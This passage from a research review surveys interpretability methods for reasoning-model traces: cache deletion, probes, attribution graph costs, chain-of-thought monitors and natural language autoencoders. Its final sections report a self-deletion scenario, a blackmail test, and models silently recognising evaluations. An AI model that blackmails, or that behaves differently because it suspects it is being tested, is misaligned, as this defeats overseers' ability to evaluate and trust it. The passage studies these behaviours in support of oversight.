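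Kontonis and colleagues tested whether the summary's stored vectors matter by keeping its wording and recomputing its keys and values without the block. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.1% to 50.8%, so the vectors evidently carried information that was missing from the words. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) makes the same point about its own method, which deletes exploratory attempts and keeps their written outcomes.

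The size of the effect is less certain. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the lower score comes from 8 runs per problem, compared with 64 for the higher one. The model was also trained on summaries whose vectors came from the full block, so the recomputed vectors differed from those in training as well as containing less information. Probes avoid this second problem, and they recovered information about the blocks that was missing from the summaries' text.

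*AbridgeKV* (2026) compresses each block of 512 tokens into learned cache entries instead of summary text, so later tokens depend on vectors that have no text of their own.

### Deleting reasoning at random

Deleting cache entries is another way to find out where a model stores the information it needs. If deleting some entries doesn't reduce accuracy, the model either didn't need them or could replace them. Engineers already delete entries to save memory, usually by scoring each one and keeping those with the highest scores. *Random Attention* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) does this without scores. It keeps the whole prompt and the latest 64 tokens, and every 64 tokens it deletes other entries at random, separately in each attention head, until the cache is back within its size limit.

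The experiments covered three Qwen3 models and Phi-4-reasoning on six tasks in mathematics, science and programming. For Qwen3-4B, the cache budgets were 19% to 28% of the usual trace length, and accuracy was 2 to 7 points lower than with the full cache. Random deletion did about as well as the best of four scoring methods. In the main comparison, it was significantly better in 31 of 60 cases and significantly worse in one, a programming task where long prompts used up much of the budget. On Qwen3-14B, tested separately, a scoring method was significantly better in three cases.

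What mattered most was whether a method kept the prompt. The table gives Qwen3-4B's accuracy with equal budgets:

| Entries kept | MATH-500, prompt unprotected | MATH-500, prompt kept | GPQA Diamond, prompt unprotected | GPQA Diamond, prompt kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapKV: most attention from recent tokens | 70.3% | 82.9% | 36.9% | 49.2% |
| R-KV: the same, minus near-duplicates | 81.0% | 81.2% | 48.2% | 47.1% |
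| VaSE: large value vectors, then a weighted draw | 80.9% | 81.2% | 46.1% | 47.0% |
| TriAttention: highest predicted attention | always keeps it | 86.4% | always keeps it | 53.3% |
| Most recent tokens | 24.6% | 84.3% | 9.3% | 51.9% |
| Random | 45.9% | 87.4% | 23.1% | 53.0% |
| Full cache | – | 93.9% | – | 56.2% |

The model still solved 84% of the MATH-500 problems with only the question and roughly the last thousand tokens. Earlier evaluations, including *Hold Onto That Thought* (2025), found that random deletion performed far worse than scoring methods. Wang and colleagues attribute that gap to the loss of the prompt.

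They infer that redundancy protects the information in a trace, because the model restates results it still needs and each head keeps its own copy of every token. To test the redundancy across heads, they inserted a fact such as "Let zq = 4729" into Qwen3-4B's traces and controlled which of the eight key-value heads kept it. When only the best single head kept the fact, the model retrieved the number in 3% of trials. The next best head alone gave 1%, but those two together gave 60%, three heads 83%, and all eight 99%. The model can therefore retrieve a fact from several heads together even when it rarely can from any one of them.

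On real MATH-500 problems, the copies across heads did not matter. Deleting the same positions in every head gave 87.1% accuracy, compared with 87.4% when positions were drawn separately for each head. Wang and colleagues conclude that restatement in the text is enough on these problems. Restatement can't preserve a fact that appears only once. When they announced a passcode 57 deletions before asking for it, random deletion never preserved it, while R-KV preserved it in 84% of the traces.

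The results on real problems could have explanations other than restatement. Entries computed before a line disappeared may still hold that line's result, as MEMENTO's summaries do. The model may also work out a lost result again from the prompt, which would fit the growth of its MATH-500 traces from an average of 5,300 tokens to 7,100. The test with the inserted fact can't distinguish between these explanations, because the surrounding text had no use for the fact and the model had no chance to write anything itself. It does show that later entries don't automatically store everything before them, since the model never retrieved the number once all heads had lost it.

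### Are there a few decisive tokens?

Other studies find that a small part of the trace matters far more than the rest. *Dynamic Thinking-Token Selection for Efficient Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored each reasoning token by the total attention it received from the tokens of the final answer. In a trace of over 12,000 tokens, only 21% scored above the mean. When the model had to answer from just the question and the highest-scoring 30% of the reasoning, it was nearly as accurate as with the full trace and much more accurate than with a random 30%.

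The budgets are similar, so they don't explain why random deletion works in one study and fails in the other. The timing probably does:

| | Wang and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When entries disappear | While the model reasons | After the reasoning is complete |
| What the model does next | Continues reasoning, then answers | Answers at once |
| Recent text under random deletion | Mostly intact | As thin as the rest |
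| Tasks | Mathematics, science, programming | Mostly mathematics, some science |

On MATH-500, an entry in Wang and colleagues' cache has about a 94% chance of surviving each deletion, so a head takes about 700 more tokens to lose half of a passage. The last lines of the trace, which often state the result, are therefore almost complete when the model answers. In the toy trace, the cache would still contain "102 plus 8 is 110". If the model instead received a random 30% of the finished trace, "110" would be included less than a third of the time, and the model would have no chance to recalculate it. Guo and colleagues' result therefore shows which tokens the model uses to state its answer, which may differ from those it needed to find the answer.

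They also trained a small network to predict the scores during generation, and report accuracy 2.6% above the best existing method at the same budget. It is unclear whether this predictor would beat random deletion, because Wang and colleagues compared random deletion only with methods that need no training.

Some cached value vectors do seem indispensable. When Chang and colleagues deleted the vectors whose components spanned the widest range, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 14.3%, 38.9 points lower than with random deletion under the same budget. The model often repeated its self-checks endlessly or wrote ungrammatical text, which suggests that these vectors keep the network working properly rather than store results of the reasoning. However, reserving space for them gave VaSE no advantage once all methods kept the prompt. This may be because many of these vectors belong to the prompt,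 so keeping it protected them too.

### Reading what a step takes from earlier text

Deleting entries shows which ones the model can do without, but not what the remaining entries contain. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, looked for information about the type of reasoning step. GPT-5 sorted passages into eight operations, such as recalling a formula, deduction and arithmetic. For each operation, the researchers computed a direction in the activations that separates it from the other seven. On Qwen3-8B, scores based on these directions had an average AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.85 for the better of two classifiers that used only the words.

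They then reran the model on the same text but prevented the first token of a step from attending to the 30 tokens before it. The score for that step's operation fell by 0.44 on average, and the fall was significant for five of the eight operations. Some drop was expected because a first token such as "So" can open almost any kind of step, so the comparison with blocking other passages is more informative. Blocking the whole previous step had a smaller effect than blocking the last 30 tokens, and blocking a random earlier stretch usually had the smallest, although few examples qualified for that test. Recall was an exception, perhaps because the cue for a formula can come from much earlier.

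These tests block only direct access to earlier text. If an earlier passage has already influenced the tokens in between, the first token can still receive the passage's content through their keys and values, so the small effect measured for distant text is likely an underestimate.

As a control, Jeong and colleagues repeated the procedure on a *Harry Potter* novel, with labels such as "question" and "assertion", and found no overall fall. This is weak evidence that the effect is specific to reasoning, because the control's directions barely separated the labels in the first place (an average AUROC of 0.55 across layers). The operation scores are also a poor guide to whether a step is correct. In traces with wrong answers, the scores identified the operation almost as well for steps with factual errors (0.96) as for steps without them (0.97).

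Attention weights also suggest that models rely on recent text. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) measured attention at the start of each reasoning step in traces from search agents. The models' own earlier reasoning received 53.7% of the attention and the search results 25.6%, although the results contained far more tokens. The most recent reasoning received the most attention. As with the receiver heads in *Thought Anchors*, however, attention alone doesn't establish that the text had an effect.

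### Value vectors as a sign of correctness

The cache is also convenient to read because the model already stores it. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Speedup*, averaged each token's value vectors over the layers and measured how much the average changed in length and direction from one token to the next. They then averaged these changes over the answer to get a correctness score that required no training. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the best version of the score reached an AUROC of 0.84 on MATH and 0.89 on TheoremQA, a set of questions that require theorems. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 0.64 and 0.75.

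The comparison with simpler scores undermines the Qwen result. A score based on the probability of the chosen tokens had an AUROC of 0.12 on MATH and 0.05 on TheoremQA, so it usually ranked wrong answers above right ones. Reversing it would give 0.88 and 0.95, better than the cache on both datasets. Some simple difference between right and wrong answers, perhaps their length, may explain both the token-probability score and the cache-based one. Neither model is reasoning-trained, although Xing and colleagues also used the caches of two reasoning models to decide when to reason at length.

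### Editing the cache

Editing the cache can test whether later tokens use its contents. Xing and colleagues describe *KV Cache Steering* (Belitsky and colleagues, 2025), a method that changes the cache once, after the model has processed the prompt. It adds vectors to the stored keys and values at each layer. The vectors come from contrasting prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning. Small models then reasoned at greater length and with more structure. Later tokens can all read the edited entries, so the edit doesn't have to be repeated at each token, as it does in ordinary steering. But the vectors represent a general style, so the method doesn't locate any particular fact or result.

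Changing one fact is harder, because its consequences may be stored elsewhere. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, replacing a field's keys and values had little effect on the model's decision, since the old conclusion was still stored at the punctuation after the field. But when the corrected value was in the text, the model followed it almost every time, even without being told to disregard the old one.

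No method yet decodes a whole cache into a list of what the model is keeping track of. Probes and trained readers work only after someone has named the property or variable to look for. A full decoder would have to combine information across heads, since a fact that is nearly useless in one head can be usable in two, and leave out stored information that later tokens never read. Researchers could check each item on its list by editing the cache. For example, if the decoder reported a 102 at the comma in "17 times 6, plus 8, is", replacing the 102 with a 92 in the cache should make the model answer 100.

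## What does it cost to run dictionaries and attribution graphs over a whole trace?

An SAE doesn't need a list of variables in advance, so running one over a whole trace would provide part of what a cache decoder should. An attribution graph would add the links between features. For a trace of 10,000 tokens, listing the active features takes little computation, but computing the full graph is infeasible.

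### Encoding a trace

Take a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, and give each layer an SAE with 65,536 features. To encode one activation, the SAE multiplies it by a matrix of 65,536 × 4,096 entries. Each entry needs one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes

2 × 65,536 × 4,096 × 32 = 17.2 billion operations.

The model's own forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, or 16 billion per token, so encoding roughly doubles the computation. A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would encode 10,000 tokens in less than half a second.

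If 50 features are active per token in each layer, the trace has 50 × 32 × 10,000 = 16 million active features. Storing each feature's index and value in 4 bytes takes 64 MB in total. The raw activations would take 2.6 GB, so a researcher with a thousand traces can keep the features on a laptop but needs a few large disks for the activations.

Training the dictionaries takes far more computing. For *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder with 131,072 features for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Together the transcoders have 34 billion parameters, four times as many as the model. The team trained them on 32 Nvidia H200 GPUs, with four passes over 10 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 8 × 10²¹ operations, or a week on those GPUs at the speed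 above. The loss had mostly levelled off after about 4,000 steps, so a much shorter run might have been nearly as good.

Researchers train a dictionary once per model and can then use it to encode any number of traces. But a dictionary trained on general text may lack the features they want, as Galichin and colleagues found, and they may then need to train one on the reasoning-trained model's own traces.

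### How to build an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the standard construction. Applied to the "110" in line 5 of the toy trace, "102 plus 8 is 110", it works like this:

1. **Transcoders.** The software runs the model on the text up to "is" and replaces the output of each feed-forward block with a sum of transcoder features.
2. **Error nodes.** The sum never matches the block's output exactly, so the software adds the difference back as an error node, one for each layer and token. The output is then identical to the model's, but error nodes have no incoming links, so the graph can't explain them.
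3. **Freezing.** The software fixes the attention weights, and the divisors that normalise each activation, at their values from this run. This makes the effect of one feature on another linear.
4. **Links.** It calculates how much each active feature s contributes to each later feature t.
5. **Pruning.** It removes nodes and links with little influence on the output. With the default settings, this leaves about a tenth of the nodes and loses 20% of the explained behaviour.
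6. **Testing.** The researchers change some of the features in the original model and check whether the effects agree with the graph.

The formula for a link is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w is the effect of one unit of s on t along all paths that don't pass through another feature. The links into a feature add up to its input before the activation function. Suppose a feature for "the answer is 110" receives 2.0 from a feature for 102, 1.2 from one for adding 8, and 0.3 from error nodes. Its input is 3.5, of which 9% remains unexplained.

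The link's value of 2.0 depends on a frozen attention weight. The feature for 102 has an activation of 4 at an earlier token. If a head at "is" gives that token 25% of its attention, and one unit of the feature would add 2 at full attention, then w is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and the link is 4 × 0.5 = 2.0.

Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can contribute to the block outputs of its own layer and all later ones. This makes graphs simpler but dictionaries larger. For the 8B model above, ordinary transcoders with 65,536 features per layer need 17 billion parameters, while cross-layer transcoders need about 150 billion. The increase comes from having 528 pairs of reading and writing layers instead of 32.

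### How the links multiply

A feature can influence any feature in a later layer at the same token or a later one. With 32 layers there are 496 such pairs of layers, and with 50 active features in each layer, one pair of tokens has

496 × 50 × 50 = 1.24 million candidate links.

A 200-token prompt has about 20,000 pairs of tokens, counting each token paired with itself, and so 25 billion candidate links. A 10,000-token trace is 50 times as long but has 2,500 times as many links, with 50 million pairs and 62 trillion links. Storing those links at 2 bytes each would take 124 terabytes.

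In practice, researchers limit the number of features they trace. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, traced only the 7,500 most influential features per graph, because the others were unlikely to matter and larger graphs were hard to fit in memory. The limit also saves time, since the software runs one backward pass per traced feature. A graph took seconds for Qwen3-0.6B and a minute or two for Qwen3-14B. The experiments ran on a GPU with 40 GB of memory but were much faster with 80 or 140 GB. Hanna and Ameisen also recommend 3 TB of disk space.

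Their prompts were short, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". At 50 active features per layer, a 200-token prompt has 320,000 active features, and the limit keeps 2.3% of them. In a 10,000-token trace it keeps 0.05%, less than one feature per token. This might still be enough if a few features have most of the influence, but tests on short prompts can't establish that. The limit also doesn't cover error nodes, and a 10,000-token trace has 320,000 of them, or 43 for every feature the limit allows.

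Another way to reduce the number of links is to keep only those with the strongest attention. Keeping 64 earlier positions per token would leave a 10,000-token trace with 640,000 token pairs instead of 50 million, and the number would grow in proportion to length. But if a head puts 60% of its attention on those positions and spreads the other 40% thinly over thousands of others, the graph loses that 40%, which could include many small influences that matter together.

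### Why did the model look back there?

When the model reaches "is" in line 5, the earlier text contains both the wrong product, 92, and the corrected one, 102. With frozen attention, the graph would include a link from 102 but would not show why the head attended to 102 rather than 92, although getting the right answer depends on this. In a long trace, a token may retrieve a result from 5,000 positions back, and selecting that position may be the hardest part of the computation.

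The problem also makes the original graphs useless for many short prompts, as Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph links the second "Sally" to the first, which explains almost nothing.

Kamath and colleagues therefore break down the attention score itself. Before the softmax, the score is a product of the residual streams at the two positions. If SAEs write the stream at the later position as Σ aᵢfᵢ and the one at the earlier position as Σ bⱼgⱼ, with feature directions f and g, then

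score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W gⱼ) + terms for biases and SAE errors

where W combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term measures how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. For "Aunt Sally", a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle was important. The researchers removed it from the first "Sally" only where selected heads compute their scores, and the model then predicted generic aunt names.

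Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each link, because a head's score matters only if the head carried information. This is hard with transcoders because two features ten layers apart can be connected through any of 32 heads in each layer or through none, which gives 33¹⁰, or about 10¹⁵, routes. They avoid this by placing an SAE at every layer, so each link crosses only one layer. But effects through the feed-forward blocks are then no longer linear, and the links may be valid only for the specific text.

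The method is promising for long traces, but it leaves out two things that matter more with length:

- **Competition.** It explains a position's score but not why other positions scored lower. To get half of a head's attention, a token has to score 5.3 higher than 200 equal competitors, or 8.5 higher than 5,000. The method can break down the competitors' scores too, but someone has to look through them for the effects that matter. With 50 features on each side, 5,000 positions give 12.5 million terms for a single head.
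- **Position.** Kamath and colleagues did not study how the model prefers the most recent of several matching names. Reasoning models often restate results, so a trace may contain five copies of 102.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach to the same gap. It splits the joint space of queries and keys into a small number of interpretable components, and attention is high when a query and a key align in one of them. These components could give a shorter explanation than millions of feature pairs.

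### One graph per step

To detect wrong reasoning steps, Zhao and colleagues built a separate graph at the last token of each step instead of one graph of the whole trace. They trained a classifier on numbers summarising each graph, such as how many features remain after pruning, how active they are and how densely they are linked, along with the probability of the most likely next token.

They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not reasoning-trained, because they expected search and backtracking to obscure what happens in a single step. The tasks were Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong steps:

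| Test task | Steps that were wrong | Best of ten simpler methods | Graphs, trained on the same task | Graphs, trained on all three | Graphs, trained on one other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.46 or 0.62 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.55 or 0.70 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.44 or 0.57 |

The graphs did best on every task when the classifier had trained on that task. Transfer to other tasks was poor, with two of the six results below chance. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors look different in different kinds of reasoning. One classifier can learn several kinds, but it needs labelled examples of each.

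Even on arithmetic, the classifier would raise many false alarms. About 12 of every 1,000 steps are wrong. A threshold that catches 95% of the wrong steps also flags 37% of the correct ones, or 366. On GSM8K, the classifier flags 80% of the correct steps.

It is also unclear how much of the signal comes from the error itself. When the researchers built the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step being judged, the AUROC was still 0.70 on GSM8K and fell only from 0.92 to 0.86 on arithmetic. The graphs may therefore partly reflect how difficult the next step is. Position in the trace could also contribute, because the dataset ends each trace at its first wrong step and none of the simpler methods was based on position or length.

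The probes in the comparison were surprisingly weak, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.56. On two of the three tasks, probes worked best at the embedding layer, before the model has computed anything. The advantage of graphs over probes may be smaller than it looks here, because Zhang and colleagues' probes for correct answers did much better, although on other models and on whole answers.

Unlike a correctness score alone, a graph can suggest what to change. For 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 7 by 14. The classifier flagged this step, and the step's graph contained a very active multiplication feature in the last layer. When Zhao and colleagues set that feature to zero, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the correct answer, 147. They present this as a proof of concept. Because the feature is in the last layer, the intervention may have done little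 more than make the word "Multiply" less likely.

Building one graph per step makes the number of graphs manageable. A 10,000-token trace takes about six hours with one graph per sentence, compared with a week with one per token, assuming a minute per graph and 29 tokens per sentence. But each graph treats the earlier text as given, so the graphs don't connect into an explanation of the whole trace. Each graph is also limited to 4,096 features, which a single token already reaches with 128 active features in each of 32 layers. Zhao and colleagues consider the method too computationally demanding for practical verification.

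### Graphs at selected tokens

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, reduce the cost further by tracing only a few tokens per sentence. Their goal is to detect traces that misrepresent how the model reached its answer. They select tokens in two stages:

1. They discard tokens that the model was nearly certain to write, as measured by entropy.
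2. They replace each remaining token with an alternative, let the model finish the sentence again, and measure how much the meaning and the model's later predictions change. They keep the tokens with the largest effects, giving extra weight to uncertain ones.

The software then builds a graph from the last selected token, using only features at the selected tokens as sources. A second network compares the resulting graphs with ordinary activations averaged over each sentence, and a large mismatch counts as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

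This method traced 62% to 69% fewer tokens than Zhao and colleagues' method on the same model and used about half the peak memory. On an 80 GB GPU, the older method ran out of memory on two of the four datasets. On the other two, the new method took 68% and 47% less time. The new method classified 69% of traces correctly on logic questions and 77% or 78% on the other three datasets, while the older method classified 68% and 63% correctly on the two it could run. Human annotators labelled the traces by visible signs, such as reasoning that only justifies an answer already chosen, so these scores don't directly test whether the graphs match the model's decision process.

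Shen and colleagues reduce computation by tracing each sentence separately, with the question as context and only the sentence's own selected tokens as sources. This leaves out long-range links. If a sentence uses a result from 5,000 tokens earlier, the graph has no node for that result. The method later connects sentences by their order and similarity, without tracing what one sentence contributed to another.

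### What more computing does not solve

Faster hardware would help with training dictionaries, tracing more features and building more graphs, but it would not shorten the time a person needs to read the graphs. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites a report that an experienced reader needs about two hours for one prompt. At that rate, reading one graph for each sentence of a 10,000-token trace would take 690 hours, or 17 working weeks.

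Birardi and Paulo automate part of the work of reading an attribution graph. They run the model on four or five variations of a prompt, record where each feature is active, and group features that respond to the same concept. For "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", their software sorted 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight groups, such as "Texas" and "say Austin". To test the groups, they suppressed the features for another state and amplified those for Texas. This changed the predicted capital to Austin for 40 of 49 states, compared with 38 when people chose the Texas features and none with random features.

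The success rate was 73% over all pairs of states but only 19% for painters' first names. The method also requires variations of the prompt that isolate one concept, which are easy to write for capitals but much harder for a "Wait" that depends on 5,000 tokens of earlier work.

Unexplained influence also accumulates when researchers trace a result backwards through several graphs. If each graph explains 80% of the influence on its target and the unexplained parts are independent, a chain of three graphs explains 0.8³ = 51% of the original influence, and a chain of ten explains 11%. Error nodes don't solve this, because they restore the correct output at each token without explaining it.

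Larger dictionaries reduce the error but have not eliminated it. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the feed-forward blocks of an 18-layer model with their largest dictionary and left out the error nodes, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's in only half of the test cases. The test included only cases where the original model's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%, so the two would probably match more often on easier tokens.

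Given these limits, attribution graphs are most practical for a few tokens that another method has already picked out. A researcher could first use AttriCoT or resampling to find the sentences with the largest effects, and reading graphs for five of them would take about ten hours. This suits a trace with a clear turning point, such as line 4 of the toy trace. It would work poorly for a hint that slightly shifts hundreds of word choices, because each graph would contain only a small part of the effect.

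## Does looking inside tell more than reading the trace?

A capable language model can read a 10,000-token trace in one call, while building attribution graphs for the same trace takes hours. The model reading the trace needs no training examples and no access to the internals of the model that wrote it. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) describe "just read the chain of thought" as one of the best safety techniques available, so an interpretability tool has to find something that such a reader misses.

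Activations may not reveal much more than the trace does. The text and the parameters determine every activation, so the reader lacks only the parameters and doesn't know how this particular model responds to the text. Activations can therefore help when the answer depends on the particular model or when the reader overlooks something in the text.

### Nine tasks that are hard for a text reader

Ivanova and colleagues built nine tasks on which GPT-5.2 did poorly out of distribution when reading the trace. Most use traces from Qwen3-32B. Seven are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a hint decided the answer. The other two involve estimating how undecided the model is partway through and choosing which sentences a shortened trace should keep.

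A single run makes a poor label, because the same partial trace can lead to different outcomes. The labels therefore come from resampling, or from forcing the model to answer early. For the yes-or-no tasks, the main score is

score = true-positive rate × true-negative rate

Guessing by coin flip gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and always answering yes gives 1 × 0 = 0.

The researchers compared four versions of GPT-5.2 with linear probes, attention probes, probes on SAE features and a word-count classifier. Two of the GPT-5.2 versions received a few labelled examples and two received none. In each pair, one version output yes or no and the other output a score from 0 to 100, which the researchers converted to yes or no using a threshold tuned on separate data.

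### Predicting when the model will stop

One of the tasks is to predict from a partial trace whether Qwen3-32B will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. The researchers prepared the test cases in three steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marks the passages where the model states a final answer, and the software cuts the trace just before one of them. The "no" cases therefore also look nearly finished.
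2. The model continues from the cut 50 times. The label is "yes" if the marker that closes the reasoning comes between the 20th and 60th token in at least 45 runs. It is "no" if the marker comes after token 200, or never, in at least 45 runs. The researchers discard all other cuts.
3. Longer partial traces are more likely to be near their end, so the researchers keep equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases within each 500-token range of lengths. For each question, the two numbers differ by at most one.

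The second step makes the labels reliable but removes the undecided cases. For example, the test would exclude a cut where 40 of the 50 runs stopped within 60 tokens, although a monitor would encounter many such points in real use.

The test in this task always consists of mathematics puzzles, and "out of distribution" means that the methods train on a mixture of other subjects and tune their thresholds on chemistry questions. Under these conditions, all the probes had an AUROC above 0.90, while every version of GPT-5.2 scored below chance.

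GPT-5.2 failed mainly because it predicted too often that the model would stop. The correct answer was "yes" in half the cases, but the versions that gave scores predicted "yes" in 93% of them, and the yes-or-no versions in 97% to 100%. A monitor that predicted "yes" for 96% of the true cases and 90% of the false ones would correctly reject only 10% of the false ones, so its score would be 0.96 × 0.10 = 0.096, compared with 0.25 for a coin flip. A better threshold would have helped only a little, because even with thresholds tuned on mathematics puzzles the AUROC was 0.60 to 0.62. Ivanova and colleagues tried only one model, at medium reasoning effort and with several prompts, and they don't claim that no text reader could do the task.

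### Word counts as a rival to probes

The probes had two advantages over GPT-5.2: they read activations, and they trained on many labelled examples. The word-count classifier had only the second. It uses a standard weighting called TF-IDF, which gives a word w the weight

weight(w) = (number of times w occurs in the trace) · log(N / n_w)

where N is the number of training traces and n_w is the number that contain w. If "therefore" occurs six times in a trace and appears in 500 of 1,000 training traces, its weight is 6 · log 2 = 4.2. If "final" occurs twice but appears in only 50 training traces, its weight is 2 · log 20 = 6.0. A word that appears in every trace gets a weight of zero. A logistic regression then learns which words point to "yes".

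This word-count classifier uses neither word order nor activations. Across the seven yes-or-no tasks, both it and the attention probes scored significantly above chance out of distribution. It also beat GPT-5.2 by a wide margin at predicting when the model would stop. Much of the probes' lead over GPT-5.2 could therefore come from training on labelled examples. To show that activations help, a probe has to beat a text classifier trained on the same examples. The studies by Kirin and by Subhnil and colleagues found that such classifiers did almost as well as their probes.

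Linear and SAE probes did far better than every text method at predicting when Gemma 3 27B would delete itself. Gemma learns that it may use a shutdown command if it gets frustrated, and the user then keeps telling it that its answer is wrong. But the versions of GPT-5.2 that gave scores had about the same AUROC as the probes. They ranked the conversations about as well and scored lower because their thresholds were badly placed. A monitor does need a usable threshold, but this result doesn't show that the activations held information missing from the text.

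### Where text readers win and where every method fails

GPT-5.2 did better than linear probes and word counts at judging whether a trace was unusually long for its question. The test paired traces that were long for their questions with traces that were short for theirs, but had nearly the same number of words, so the task required estimating how much reasoning each question normally needs. GPT-5.2 can estimate this because it can simulate solving the problem. An attention probe, however, did about as well as the better versions of GPT-5.2.

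The results for two other tasks depended on whether the test resembled the training data. In the hint task, a user mentions that "a Stanford professor" prefers one option, and the method must decide whether this changed the model's answer. The hint always points to the correct option, because when an earlier version used wrong hints, a monitor could reach an AUROC above 0.96 just by checking the answer. In the uncertainty task, the method predicts the entropy of the model's forced answer. The score is R², the share of variation explained, which is negative when the predictions are worse than always predicting the average.

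| Method | Hint, familiar questions | Hint, new kind of question | Uncertainty, familiar questions | Uncertainty, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.42 | −0.88 |
| GPT-5.2, no examples | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.25 | −1.64 |
| Word counts | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.15 | negative |

The attention probe scored 0.67, well above both text methods, which is some of the best evidence in the testbed for using activations. However, the score comes from only 20 questions about everyday physics. The probe may have failed on uncertainty because the scale of entropy varies between datasets. Average entropy was about 0.03 on one of the new datasets and 0.45 on another, so a probe could rank cases correctly and still predict the wrong values.

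No method did much better than chance on two tasks. The first was deciding whether a trace led to an answer that the model rarely gives. A single trace may contain no information about how often the model would answer differently. The second was predicting from the trace whether the model would later report more or less confidence than usual. This task has an extra obstacle, because when the model rates its confidence, it can see its earlier answer but not the reasoning behind it.

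Shortening a trace was also hard. The researchers always kept the last five sentences and used each method to choose a few earlier ones. The best single sentence to keep was often near the beginning, from which attention-based methods rarely selected.

A good score can come from a shortcut. On a task of detecting whether the model was giving in to a user's opinion, a baseline that measured only how undecided the model was reached an AUROC of 0.83 out of distribution, close to the best methods. A probe that only detects hard questions has the same kind of problem.

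Ivanova and colleagues chose tasks for the testbed where a text reader does badly, and they had to make most of these tasks somewhat artificial because text readers already do well in realistic settings. The number of wins in the testbed therefore isn't an estimate of how often activations help in general.

### Turning an activation into a description

The methods in the testbed all answer a question that someone has already asked. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a method for finding things that nobody thought to ask about. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles an SAE, but it represents an activation as a paragraph of English instead of a list of features. It consists of two language models, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, and its training repeats four steps:

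1. The software takes an activation h from one layer of the model under study, usually about two thirds of the way up, and scales it to length 1.
2. The verbalizer, a modified copy of the model, receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description z.
3. The reconstructor, a copy cut off after the same layer, reads z and produces a vector ĥ.
4. Both models update to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor trains by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, since no gradient passes through the sampled words of z.

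This objective doesn't require readable descriptions, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first train both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation, then penalise the verbalizer for moving too far from that style.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the reconstruction error divided by the activations' average squared distance from their mean. If that average is 0.5 and the error is 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. The fraction was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished NLAs.

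Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where the model answered in Russian, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

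Neither discovery proves that reading the text would have failed. The researchers also tested whether descriptions contained facts such as a user's occupation, and acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably score high on all these tests.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

The audit's most important finding came from a blackmail scenario like the one Macar and colleagues used. Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail and never mentioned a test in its reasoning, but a description of its activations included the phrase "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

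To measure how often this happens, the researchers described activations at 50 random tokens of each response. A language model then judged whether each description showed awareness of a test, and a transcript counted as aware if even one did. This rule is sensitive to rare mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, independently of the others, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware.

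Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes it is in a test, so the researchers ran three indirect checks:

- **Tests against real use.** Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a rate of 16% on a test of destructive actions in coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai. Opus 4.6 never voiced any suspicion in the destructive-coding test. Across 16 tests, the rate was above 5% in ten, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.
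- **Steering.** Adding a steering vector for being in a test raised the rate in all six tests where the researchers tried it, and subtracting the vector lowered it.
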